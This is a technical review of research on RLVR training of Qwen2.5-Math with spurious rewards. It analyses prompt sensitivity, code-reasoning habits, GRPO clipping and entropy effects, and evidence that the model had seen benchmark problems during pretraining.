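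They also trained the model with the ground-truth, format and random rewards under each of the five prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing. These runs are relevant to the commenter's objection that a better setup might lift every score equally. Shao and colleagues report that models trained with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended with similar scores. They do not report this for the other two prompts. If the SimpleRL-Zoo runs start 13.8 points higher and end with about the same score, their gains must be about 13.8 points smaller. For random rewards, that would leave roughly two points of the 15.6-point gain at step 150, or between seven and eight points of the full 21.4. These are estimates from a verbal description of the curves, but the prompt and decoding are the same at the start and end of each run, unlike in the audit's subtraction.

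### What format and incorrect-label rewards still tell the model

A format reward gives some information about correctness even though it ignores whether the answer is right. A response without a readable answer can never count as right, so all the correct responses are among those the reward favours. Suppose 13 of 16 rollouts have a box and three do not. Each boxed response gets an advantage of about +0.48 and each of the others gets about −2.08, so training pushes hard against the three responses that are certain to fail.

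A response also has to reach its end to earn the reward. Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models do, and a response stuck in a loop may never reach its boxed answer. To test how much this mattered, they used another reward that ignores correctness, which gave 0 to any response containing a string repeated more than ten times and 1 to every other response. Both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models improved very little or got worse.

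The incorrect-label reward contains a weaker version of the same signal, since a response needs a readable answer to match any label. In the earlier example, six of 16 rollouts matched the wrong label. If three of the other ten had no readable answer, the 13 with one would get an average advantage of about +0.18, and the other three would get −0.77. The reward still favours finishing the response and boxing the answer, even though it penalizes every correct answer in the group.

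Shao and colleagues also hypothesize that many wrong labels reward mostly sound solutions. This would add a second kind of information, but they don't report how close their labels were to the correct answers. The effect would also have to outweigh the penalty on fully correct solutions, which contain many of the same sound steps.

A random reward carries neither kind of information, because a rambling response with no answer has the same expected advantage as a finished one. Wu and colleagues attribute some small, unstable gains on freshly generated problems, under both incorrect-label and random rewards, to "the learning of format". They cite Shao and colleagues, who proposed that mechanism only for incorrect labels. A model trained on random rewards may well end up boxing more of its answers, but not because the reward favors boxed answers.

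Learning the answer format also raises a model's score only if the model already has ability that poor formatting hides. The format reward did not help OLMo2-7B, even though its low starting score left plenty of room for this kind of gain.

### How much of each gain a prompt can reproduce

The fairest way to estimate how much of the gain comes from answer format and a low starting score is to change only the prompt and measure how far the untrained model's score rises from 49.4%, with the same group running both tests. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt gives a moderate estimate because it is an ordinary prompt from the literature. The placeholder text gives a high estimate because Shao and colleagues chose it for its effect.

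| Reward | Gain from training, in points | Share matched by SimpleRL-Zoo prompt (13.8 points) | Share matched by placeholder text (19.4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 13.8 | 100% | more than 100% |
| Random | 21.4 | 64% | 91% |
| Incorrect label | 24.1 | 57% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 51% | 72% |
| Ground truth | 29.1 | 47% | 67% |

On these numbers, the gain from the format reward needs no further explanation. For incorrect labels, the account covers between about half and four fifths of the gain, and it also explains why the reward would push the model in that direction. The last row matters for ordinary RLVR because a better prompt could have produced half or more of this model's gain from correct answers.

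Gains of equal size don't prove that a prompt and a training run fix the same problems. Checking this requires the individual responses, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask future papers to release them along with the trained models. For random rewards, the account can explain where most of the 21.4 points could come from, but not why rewards assigned by coin flip would lead the model to gain them.

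## The habit of reasoning in code

Changing the prompt can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score almost as much as training with random rewards can, so the untrained model evidently had useful ways of solving problems that it did not always use. Shao and colleagues looked for methods that RLVR makes more frequent, and their main example is code reasoning.

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers are right more often with code than without, writing code more often will raise its score even though it has learned no new mathematics.

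### A program that never runs

One response printed in the paper solves the MATH-500 problem about the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model states the distance formula, substitutes the coordinates, and says it will compute the result in Python. It then writes a short program that applies the formula and prints the result. A line below the program begins with "output:" and gives 10.816653826391969.

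The model had no code interpreter, so no program ran. It generated that number one token at a time, like the rest of the text, yet the number is correct to fourteen decimal places.

However, the answer must be in simplest radical form, not a decimal. The model returns to the formula, works out √(36 + 81) = √117 = √(9 · 13), and gives 3√13. It gets the right answer from algebra done after the program, and could have reached it without any code. In another printed response, about polar coordinates, the model finds both coordinates first and writes a program only to confirm them. But when it converts 999 to base six, it relies on its predicted output and gives 4323 instead of 4343.

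### Where the habit may come from

Shao and colleagues varied the base-six question to see what triggers the code. When they replaced 999 with 1000, 998 or 100, the model wrote much the same program and got all three answers right. They then reworded the question to ask how to express 999, 998 or 100 objects using only the digits 0 to 5. The model recognized each task as a base-six conversion, but it worked through the division in plain language and wrote no code. It got two of the three right, including the one with 999.

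The researchers infer that the model writes code when a question is worded like training problems that came with code solutions, and that the mathematics matters less than the wording. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on three rewordings of a single problem.

Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, discussed the first results in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. He suggested that Alibaba may have used mathematical tools to prepare synthetic solutions for training the model, using questions with the same wording as MATH problems but different numbers. He said nobody outside the company can be sure without the training data. For comparison, he reported that OpenAI's o3, without code, got about eight decimal places right on the calculation shown in the post, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went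 wrong at the fourth.

### Code and accuracy before training

To measure the habit, Shao and colleagues counted every response that contained the string "python". This is easy to check, but it makes no distinction between a program that produced the answer and one that merely decorated it. Four of the models they tested on MATH-500 wrote code before training:

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
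|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The June 2025 paper gives two different accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers without code, 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in the table. The 28.0% must be right. The model wrote code for 325 of the 500 problems and got 198 of those right. Its overall score of 49.4% is 247 right answers, which leaves 49 right among the 175 answers without code. Those 175 answers are 35.0% of the total, so someone probably copied that share into the accuracy column. The revised abstract repeats the 65% share of answers with code but gives no accuracy for either kind of answer.

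The two math models did much better when they wrote code, while the other two models in the table, which Shao and colleagues call "Bad-Code" models, did worse. The comparisons for the "Bad-Code" models rest on few answers without code, only 39 from Qwen2.5-7B and ten from OLMo2-7B-SFT (the version fine-tuned on example answers). The Llama models, the OLMo2-7B base model and the small general Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code at all.

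This pattern fits the broad results with spurious rewards fairly well. The math models have a useful habit that training can strengthen, while Llama and OLMo have either no such habit or a harmful one. Qwen2.5-1.5B fits less well, since it had no code habit before training but still improved with format and incorrect-label rewards.

### Code use during training

Under every reward except the random one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose from 65% to around 90% within the first 15 steps, and its accuracy rose with it. Under random rewards, code use rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

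With the ground-truth reward, code use rose just as sharply but then fell, while the model's plain-language answers became more accurate. By step 150 the model was writing code for only 47.4% of the problems, less than before training, but it had the highest score of the five runs. Shao and colleagues took this change in its solutions as evidence of real learning. Code use under the majority-vote reward had also fallen by then, to 72.4%.

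The general model, Qwen2.5-7B, instead wrote less code under the ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards, and its score rose as it did so. "Spurious Rewards" concludes that training pushes a model toward whichever strategy it is better at. One would expect this from a reward for correct answers, because the more accurate strategy earns it more often.

### Which problems supplied the gain

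Shao and colleagues then asked how much of the improvement came from changes of strategy. They compared the model's answer to each problem before training and after 150 steps, and sorted the 500 problems into four groups according to whether the model had used code each time. The contribution of a group $d$ is its share of the net gain in correct answers:

$$C_d = \frac{\text{correct in } d \text{ after training} - \text{correct in } d \text{ before}}{\text{correct in all 500 after training} - \text{correct in all 500 before}}$$

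Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained an average of 23.5 points across the five rewards. Problems on which the model switched from reasoning in language to reasoning in code accounted for 58.3% of that gain. Problems on which it stayed in language accounted for 21.4%, those on which it stayed in code for 11.6%, and those on which it switched from code to language for 8.6%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, switching from language to code accounted for 78.7% of the gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9% came from switching from code to language.

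The rewards differ widely around the 58.3% average, and the differences can be calculated from the counts in the paper's charts. Two of the charts print group sizes that don't add up, but the correct sizes can be worked out from the totals and percentages. With those corrections, the calculated shares average to the published 58.3%.

| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | Net gain in correct answers | Gain on the 325 problems first answered with code | Gain on the 175 first answered without | Share of gain from language to code |
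|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47.4% | 144 | 46 | 98 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 72.4% | 135 | 38 | 97 | 50% |
| Incorrect label | 86.0% | 121 | 32 | 89 | 59% |
| Format | 93.2% | 110 | 19 | 91 | 75% |
| Random | 82.0% | 78 | −2 | 80 | 82% |

Under random rewards, all of the net gain came from the 175 problems that the model had answered without code before training. On the other 325, it did very slightly worse after training. The five rewards differed greatly in how much they improved accuracy on the 325 problems, but each added between 80 and 98 correct answers among the 175. Almost any training fixed something that was wrong with the original answers to those 175 problems.

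Switching to code may explain the improvement under the format and random rewards, which moved 152 and 142 of the 175 problems to code. But the ground-truth reward produced the largest improvement while moving only 72. Accuracy on the 103 problems it left in language rose from 28.2% to 88.3%, so the model could correct its answers with or without code.

### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding code

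All of this evidence is observational, so Shao and colleagues also intervened on the habit. In the simplest experiment, they did no training and forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change in points | MATH-500, usual opening | MATH-500, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4% | 64.4% |
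| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Encouraging Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason in code produced about 70% of the gain that random rewards produced over the full run. This is good evidence that encouraging code helps the Qwen math models and hurts Llama.

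Forcing answers to open with the Python sentence is not a clean test of code frequency. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers and was right in 39.9% of those, so a shift to code in every answer should have lowered its score by only a point or two. Its score fell by 19.4 points, so the forced sentence did something besides making code more common. The placeholder Latin text also raised the 7B math model's score more than the Python sentence did, so a gain from a new opening is weak evidence about why the opening helped.

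In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models with a reward of 1 if a response contained "python" and 0 if it didn't. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers. Both math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

In the third experiment, Shao and colleagues tried to block the habit by changing the existing rewards so that a response earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". If the gains depend on reasoning in code, they should shrink under these rewards.

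Banning code eliminated the format reward's gains, as the hypothesis predicts. With the incorrect-label reward, the model reached the same MATH-500 score as it had without the ban, though its gains on AMC and AIME were smaller. The ground-truth reward also still worked. The habit therefore seems necessary for the format reward's gain but not for the incorrect-label reward's gain on MATH-500, the benchmark at the centre of the dispute. These runs lasted only about 60 steps.

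The ban had a different effect on models that are bad at code. OLMo2-7B-SFT had lost accuracy under the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but with the ban it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, evidently because the ban steered it away from a harmful habit.

The same design can't settle the question for random rewards. A coin-flip reward that is withheld from every response containing code is no longer random, because it favors responses without code. The experiment would show the effect of discouraging code, not the effect of a random reward on a model that lacks the habit of reasoning in code.

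### Code as a cause or a marker

Answers with code could be more accurate simply because the model writes code on easier problems, or on problems it remembers better from pretraining. The rewording test gives some reason to suspect this, because the habit appeared only with familiar wording.

The counts by group are evidence against the simplest form of this objection, that the 175 problems first answered without code were harder. If they had been, the trained model should still have done worse on them than on the 325 it had first answered with code, but it did better on them under all five rewards. After training with random rewards, for instance, it solved 73.7% of the 175 and 60.3% of the 325. The low accuracy of the original answers without code must have had some other cause.

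Memorization is harder to rule out as an explanation. Wu and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that training helps the model retrieve memorized answers, not a method of working in code. A model could recall an answer equally well with or without a program around it.

Repetition is a more likely cause of the poor answers. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math's answers with code often avoid the loops that spoil its other answers. Under the usual prompt, about 105 of the 500 responses had no readable final answer. The paper does not report how many of these were among the 175 responses without code. In the extreme case where all of them were, the remaining 70 or so would include 49 right answers, for an accuracy of about 70%, which is higher than the accuracy with code. So the gap between 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it could come largely from responses that never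 finished.

After training with each of the five rewards, the model was more accurate without code than with it. With random rewards, its accuracy was 80.0% without code and 61.7% with it. The problems it still answered in language may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that language is the better method for this model. But it does make it hard to argue that using language was the reason for the model's original 28.0% accuracy without code.

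"Spurious Rewards" also reports that a reward for avoiding repetition raised both math models' scores, which is evidence that code is not the only habit involved. The paper suggests that several patterns go along with correct answers in these models, and that RLVR can easily bring out any of them. The rewards in the second experiment may have combined two such effects, because rewarding the word "python" also discourages the looping answers in plain language.

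On some tasks, a model can gain from random rewards without a habit of reasoning in code. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct wrote no code on MATH-500, but when Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it random rewards in *Mirage or Method?*, its accuracy on one set of logic puzzles rose from 60.4% to 69.2%.

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called the habit of reasoning in code an illuminating case study and "not a complete explanation". In the summary for the ICML version, they describe it as correlated with better performance. Judging by their experiments, writing code is one effective way for Qwen2.5-Math to avoid its bad answers, and probably the main way under the format reward.

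Random rewards are equally likely for answers in code and answers in natural language, so the usefulness of code cannot explain why its frequency rose from 65% to 95.6% under random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute that rise to clipping.

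## Whether clipping turns random rewards into a training signal

Random rewards and penalties cancel on average only if training acts on both, and the clip in GRPO's objective removes the effect of some of them. Shao and colleagues argue that the remaining rewards and penalties can push the model in a consistent direction, and that this is why Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code after training with random rewards.

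### The expected update, case by case

For a token in a rollout, let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round, and let A be the rollout's advantage. The gradient of the objective is the direction in which training moves the model's parameters to increase the objective.

If A is positive (a reward), the objective equals ρA until ρ reaches 1 + ε and then stays flat, so the gradient is A∇ρ below that limit and zero above it. If A is negative (a penalty), the objective is flat while ρ is below 1 − ε, so the gradient is zero there and A∇ρ above that limit.

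With random rewards, A has nothing to do with the content of the response, so one can hold ρ fixed and average over the coin flips. Write μ for the probability that A is positive, multiplied by its average size when it is. Since the expected advantage is zero, the negative advantages contribute exactly −μ. For a fair coin and a group of 16, μ is about 0.48. The average gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}_A[\nabla J] = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

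Suppose a token started the round at a probability of 0.50 and earlier updates have raised it to 0.65, so that ρ is 1.3. The clip removes the upward push if the token's rollout is rewarded, but the downward push still applies if the rollout is penalized, so on average training pushes the token down. If the token had fallen to 0.35, only the upward push would apply. Between 0.40 and 0.60, both pushes apply and cancel on average.

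This averaging requires A and ρ to be independent. That is a fair assumption for Shao and colleagues' runs, because they use each rollout in only one of the eight updates in a round. Any earlier changes to the probabilities of its tokens during that round therefore came from other rollouts. If training used each rollout several times, a rewarded response would already have raised the probabilities of its own tokens after the first pass, and the formula would need a correction.

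### Why likely tokens might gain

So far, clipping is only a brake that pulls the model back toward its frozen copy. To get from there to a preference for familiar behaviour, Shao and colleagues borrow an argument that the developers of a training system called DAPO had made about ordinary rewards. As the DAPO passage quoted by Interconnects puts it, the upper limit makes it easy to raise a token that is already likely and very hard to raise an unlikely one. The reason is that the limits are proportional to the starting probability. With ε at 0.2 they are:

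| Probability at the start of the round | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the token at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit. Its own clip never pushes it down, but does push it up whenever it falls below 0.68. Any token that starts above about 0.83 can likewise only be pushed up by its own clip. The token at 0.50 is pushed down if it rises too far and up if it falls too far, and so is the token at 0.02, but after a much smaller change. Shao and colleagues infer that, over many rounds, the model concentrates on what it already tends to write.

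This argument overlooks that tokens compete for the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one at 0.85 and the other at 0.15. The rarer token has limits of 0.12 and 0.18. If the likely token rises to 0.90, the rarer one falls to 0.10, below its lower limit. The formula then pushes the rarer token up, which pushes the likely one down. If the likely token falls to 0.80, the rarer one rises to 0.20, and the push goes the other way. Responses that contain the rarer token can therefore push the likely one down. A tilt in the likely token's favour appears only after a large drop, to below 0.68, when both tokens' clips push it up. The formula mainly predicts resistance to large changes in either direction, so the case for a steady bias toward familiar behaviour depends on experiments.

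Shao and colleagues argue that the bias acts on every model but helps only those whose dominant habits are good. This fits Llama, which had no code habit to strengthen, and the fine-tuned OLMo model, whose habit was harmful. It fits the general model Qwen2.5-7B less well, since that model was also less accurate with code but still gained from random rewards. Clipping may have strengthened some other, more useful habit in that model, but then the explanation no longer predicts which models will gain.

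### One reward in a thousand responses

The run that gave each response a 0.001 chance of a reward is a useful test of the idea. About 1.6% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one reward (1 − 0.999¹⁶), and the other 98.4% would have no effect on training.

The few remaining groups have a strong effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards are the same. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general formula. If a group has $n^+$ rewarded and $n^-$ unrewarded responses, each rewarded one has an advantage of

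$$\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$$

With eight rewards in a group of 16, this is 1. With a single reward it is √15, the 3.87 mentioned earlier, so training pushes almost four times as hard toward the rewarded response. Many optimizers (the programs that turn gradients into parameter changes) also take larger steps when recent gradients have been small. Together, these effects mean a model can change a lot from very few rewards.

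It's less clear that clipping could steer that movement. The average push μ is about 0.004 at these odds, less than a hundredth of its value for a fair coin. Clipping also has an effect only if an earlier update in the same round has moved the model away from its frozen copy and a later minibatch contains a reward. At an average of one reward per 1,024 responses, nearly three rounds in four have one reward or none. In those rounds, the model is still identical to the frozen copy when training reaches any rewarded response, unless the optimizer has carried over momentum from earlier rounds. Yet this run ended with a gain in the same range as the others, which is harder to explain by clipping than by the model drifting at random until it reaches a better way of answering.

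### Training without the clip

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on fair-coin rewards without clipping, for about 650 steps. They removed the clip in three ways:

- They deleted it from the program that computes the objective.
- They enlarged the minibatch to all 1,024 rollouts, so that each round had only one update and no token could be outside the limits.
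- They cut the number of questions per round from 64 to eight, which also left one update per round.

None of the three settings produced a robust gain or the rise in code use seen with clipping. The average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its rollouts increased during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as one would expect if clipping makes the model favor the outputs it already tends to produce.

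Shao and colleagues then repeated the comparison over 200 steps with several random seeds, which fix a run's chance events. Averaged over seeds, the runs with clipping improved and the others did not. Among the runs without clipping, those with one update per round stayed within a narrow range, while those with the clip deleted from the program were extremely erratic, and some of them reached high scores. They suggest that the noise of 16-response groups, combined with the instability of unclipped training, can accidentally reinforce useful patterns.

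Two of the three methods also reduce the number of updates. A standard round has eight updates, so 650 steps with one update each contain about as many updates as 81 standard rounds, and 200 steps contain as many as 25. Even with clipping, the random reward took longer than the others to have its full effect, so these runs may have stayed flat because they did much less training. The large minibatch also averages out more of the noise in each update. Deleting the clip is the only method that keeps the number of updates the same, and the only one with which some runs improved a lot. This experiment doesn't justify the more confident wording in Shao and colleagues' 2026 revision.

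### Gains with the clip removed

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model and training problems but got a different result. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it could decline.

They also tried tighter clips of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. If clipping produced the gains, a tighter clip should make them larger, faster or more reliable. Some runs still failed to improve at both settings, and the successful ones ended at about 70% on MATH-500 however tight the clip was. A tighter clip mostly made the results of the successful runs more alike. When they cut the group size from 16 to eight, most runs still improved, but the results varied more.

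Shao and colleagues' random-reward run also ended at roughly 70 percent, which is about what the untrained model scores when prompted with the bare question or the placeholder Latin. Successful runs seem to stop at about the level the model can already reach with a better prompt, whatever effect clipping has.

It isn't clear why the two groups disagree about clipping. Chen and colleagues say they matched Shao and colleagues' settings except for the prompt. They used the default Qwen prompt from the training program verl, which tells the model to box its answer, and they say Shao and colleagues left this instruction out. But Shao and colleagues list the same instruction as the system message in their main Qwen2.5-Math runs, so Chen and colleagues seem to be mistaken, at least about those runs. The software also differs, since Shao and colleagues followed the evaluation setup of another program,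 OpenRLHF. Such small differences could matter because the model is so sensitive to its prompt.

### A large random term and a small steady one

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that clipping is too weak to act as a training signal. They split a response's objective into the raw term, which is what it would be without clipping, and the correction made by the upper limit. They then prove a ceiling on the average absolute size of the correction. A slightly simplified version is

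$$\mathbb{E}|C| \le \sqrt{G-1}\left[\sqrt{2pLR\,\phi(R)} + L\,(R-1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{p}\,\right]$$

Here $C$ is the total correction for a response of $L$ tokens, $G$ is the group size, and $p$ is the share of tokens above the upper limit. The largest ratio that one step could produce is $R = e^{\eta/\pi_{\min}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability any token can have. The function $\phi(R)$ is $R\log R - R + 1$.

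They calculate that the raw term is at least 17 times as large as the correction. Plausible values give about the same ratio. With a 4,096-token response, a group of 16, a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a smallest probability of one in a million, and 0.1% of tokens above the limit, the correction is at most about 231. The raw term is roughly 4,096 times the average absolute advantage of 0.967, or about 3,961.

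Both numbers are absolute values, so they don't show direction. Under random rewards, the raw term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it tends to cancel from one update to the next. A correction that usually pointed the same way would accumulate, and could outweigh a random term 17 times its size well before the end of a training run. In a game where each turn adds or subtracts 17 points by coin flip and also adds one point for certain, the coin flips typically move the total by about 17√N points after N turns, while the certain points add up to N. The two are equal after 289 turns. A 300-step run has 2,400 updates, and after that many turns the certain points come to 2,400 and the coin flips to about 830.

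The comparison also overstates clipping's potential effect, though, because the bound limits only the size of the correction, and corrections in different directions can cancel. What remains could be far smaller than a seventeenth of the raw term, and would then need many more updates to show. The size comparison therefore can't establish whether clipping has a decisive effect or none.

### Clipping and policy entropy

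The best evidence that the effects of clipping add up over a run comes from Chen and colleagues' own measurements of policy entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses and low when it nearly always gives the same one. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on random rewards, its entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected no more than one token in 500.

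An earlier formula for how training changes entropy predicts no change at all under random rewards. It relates the change to the correlation between a response's probability and its advantage, and random rewards make that correlation zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the formula ignores clipping and keeps only the largest term in the calculation. Their more exact result for a single unclipped step is

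$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -c_G\,\Phi(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\eta^2$$

where $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy, $c_G$ is a positive constant that depends on the group size, and $\Phi$ depends on how lopsided the model's choices already are. For a choice between two options, Φ is positive when the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82, and negative above that. Random updates thus tend to make a fairly even choice more lopsided and a very lopsided one more even. The researchers estimated Φ for the real model by sampling 64 responses to each of 500 training questions. It was negative for 358 of them, which fits the rise in entropy they saw without clipping. Adding the clip to the calculation introduces a further term that can lower entropy.

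These results support part of Shao and colleagues' explanation, since they confirm that clipping makes the model more predictable. The two groups disagree about whether this causes the gain in accuracy. A model that becomes more predictable gives its most common answers even more often, which improves accuracy only if those answers tend to be right.

Chen and colleagues tested the connection by training the same model on harder problems from past AIME contests. With clipping, entropy fell as before, but the MATH-500 score fluctuated without improving much over 20 passes through the data, and one run converged to a poor solution as its entropy dropped. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse. In one of the improving runs, accuracy and entropy rose together. The researchers conclude that entropy has no direct causal effect on accuracy and that clipping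 mainly keeps training stable. As an example, they cite a Llama-based model that gained 11 points without clipping, then collapsed when its gradients exploded.

Clipping may still have contributed to the gains on the easier DeepScaleR problems, where the model's most likely answers are more often correct. But clipping can't be necessary for those gains if runs without it reach the same scores.

### Algorithms that stay flat

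*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses random rewards to test the training algorithms themselves. Under a random reward, every model earns the same amount on average, so the true policy gradient, the direction that would increase expected reward, is zero. An algorithm that follows this gradient should produce a flat training curve when averaged over seeds. If the averaged curve consistently rises or falls, the algorithm must be doing something other than following the gradient.

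The paper compares four algorithms for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset. RLoo compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation or clipping. REBEL uses regression to fit the differences in reward between pairs of responses. Both left performance unchanged under random rewards and improved it under correct ones. The paper calls the other two, PPO and GRPO, heuristic because clipping and normalization can make them depart from the true gradient. Both changed performance considerably under random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

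In a second experiment, Oertell and colleagues used no language model, only a choice between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever action the starting policy already favoured, while REINFORCE, a basic algorithm without clipping, did not. Shao and colleagues describe the same bias, and this experiment is stronger evidence for it than their formula, which mostly predicts that clipping limits how much the policy changes. Oertell and colleagues note the resemblance and agree that GRPO has a bias of its own, but their language-model runs give no reason to expect that bias to improve performance in mathematics.

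Comparing GRPO with RLoo doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Under random rewards, this division can't create a preferred direction, since the expected advantage remains zero, but it makes the steps larger. When half of a group of 16 responses get a reward, the advantages are ±1 in GRPO and about ±0.53 in RLoo. Unless the optimizer compensates for this difference, the policy will drift further under GRPO at the same learning rate, and RLoo's results may stay flat partly because its steps are smaller.

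Chen and colleagues respond that these experiments are not directly comparable with the others. Oertell and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, a quarter of what the model can handle, trained on MATH instead of DeepScaleR, and used a learning rate one fifth as large and batches half the size. These differences could plausibly explain the direction of the change, because a short cap could cut off many solutions and smaller batches make the updates noisier. They explain less well why there was a change at all, since a smaller learning rate should have made the change under GRPO smaller.

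### What drift between seeds can explain

Even when the expected update is zero, thousands of random updates can move the model far from where it started in a single run. This drift is enough to explain Oertell and colleagues' two seeds, the erratic runs without clipping, and the failures among Chen and colleagues' clipped runs. A rise or fall in a single run is therefore very weak evidence about what random rewards do.

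Drift equally likely to raise or lower scores would not explain why the reported gains outnumber the losses. Shao and colleagues trained with four different nonzero probabilities of reward, and the score rose every time. If the score were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, it would rise in all four once in 16 attempts. The paper also reports consistent gains over several seeds.

One possible reason is that the model's starting score was unusually low. All four alternative prompts raised the untrained model's score, even the meaningless one. If so many changes to the input help, random changes to the parameters may also help more often than they hurt. This is a conjecture, and some filler text did not help.

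The curves fit this explanation. In the runs with different odds, the score wandered for a while, rose, and then stayed high. Random rewards also change a model less once it has become more predictable. If all 16 responses to a question are identical, for example, their advantages still add up to zero, so the pushes on each token cancel exactly. A run that happens to reach a good and fairly predictable way of answering will therefore tend to stay there. By lowering entropy, clipping could help keep the run there, even if it didn't lead it there. It could also keep a run at a poor solution, as it seems to have done in the run on AIME problems.

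There are too few runs to measure how strong any tilt is. If a run were equally likely to improve or decline, at least five of six would improve about 11% of the time. Differences in setup also make the strength harder to measure. For example, Wu and colleagues penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, which limits any drift, while the other two groups set this penalty to zero. A clean test of clipping would need dozens of seeds with and without it, with the same prompt and number of updates in every run.

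## Evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the benchmark problems

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves when trained with random rewards because it had seen the benchmark problems during pretraining, probably along with solutions. The AAAI conference published their paper in March 2026.

### Completing a problem from its first words

Wu and colleagues had no access to Alibaba's training data, so they looked for signs of contamination in the model's output. In their partial-prompt test, they cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and had the model continue it by greedy decoding, without a chat template. They then measured how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct final answer.

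One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must be one of the seven divisors of 24 greater than 1. The first 40% of the problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", gives no hint of powers or of the number 24. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, worked through a solution and answered 7. Llama3.1-8B continued the same words with a muddled question about divisors less than 50, added five answer options and chose 16.

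The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B when given the first 60% of each problem. The last column shows Qwen's accuracy when given the whole problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen reproduces the rest | Llama reproduces the rest | Qwen answers correctly | Llama answers correctly | Qwen, whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 2.4% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 1.2% | 53.0% |
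| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 14.7% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7.0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the missing text of 273 of the 500 problems, and Llama restored 19. Given only the first 40% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 196 and Llama restored 3. The published example came from the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, which restored 41 from the same 40%, so it is not typical of that model's results.

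### Old benchmarks and new ones

Competition problems follow conventions, so a model could sometimes restore missing text without having seen it. A model that was only guessing in this way should do about as well on new problems in the same style. The 2024 and 2025 AIME problems have the same format, but only the 2024 problems are older than the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the missing text in six of the 30 problems from 2024 and in none from 2025. If those six successes had been equally likely to come from either year, all six would have come from 2024 only about 1% of the time.

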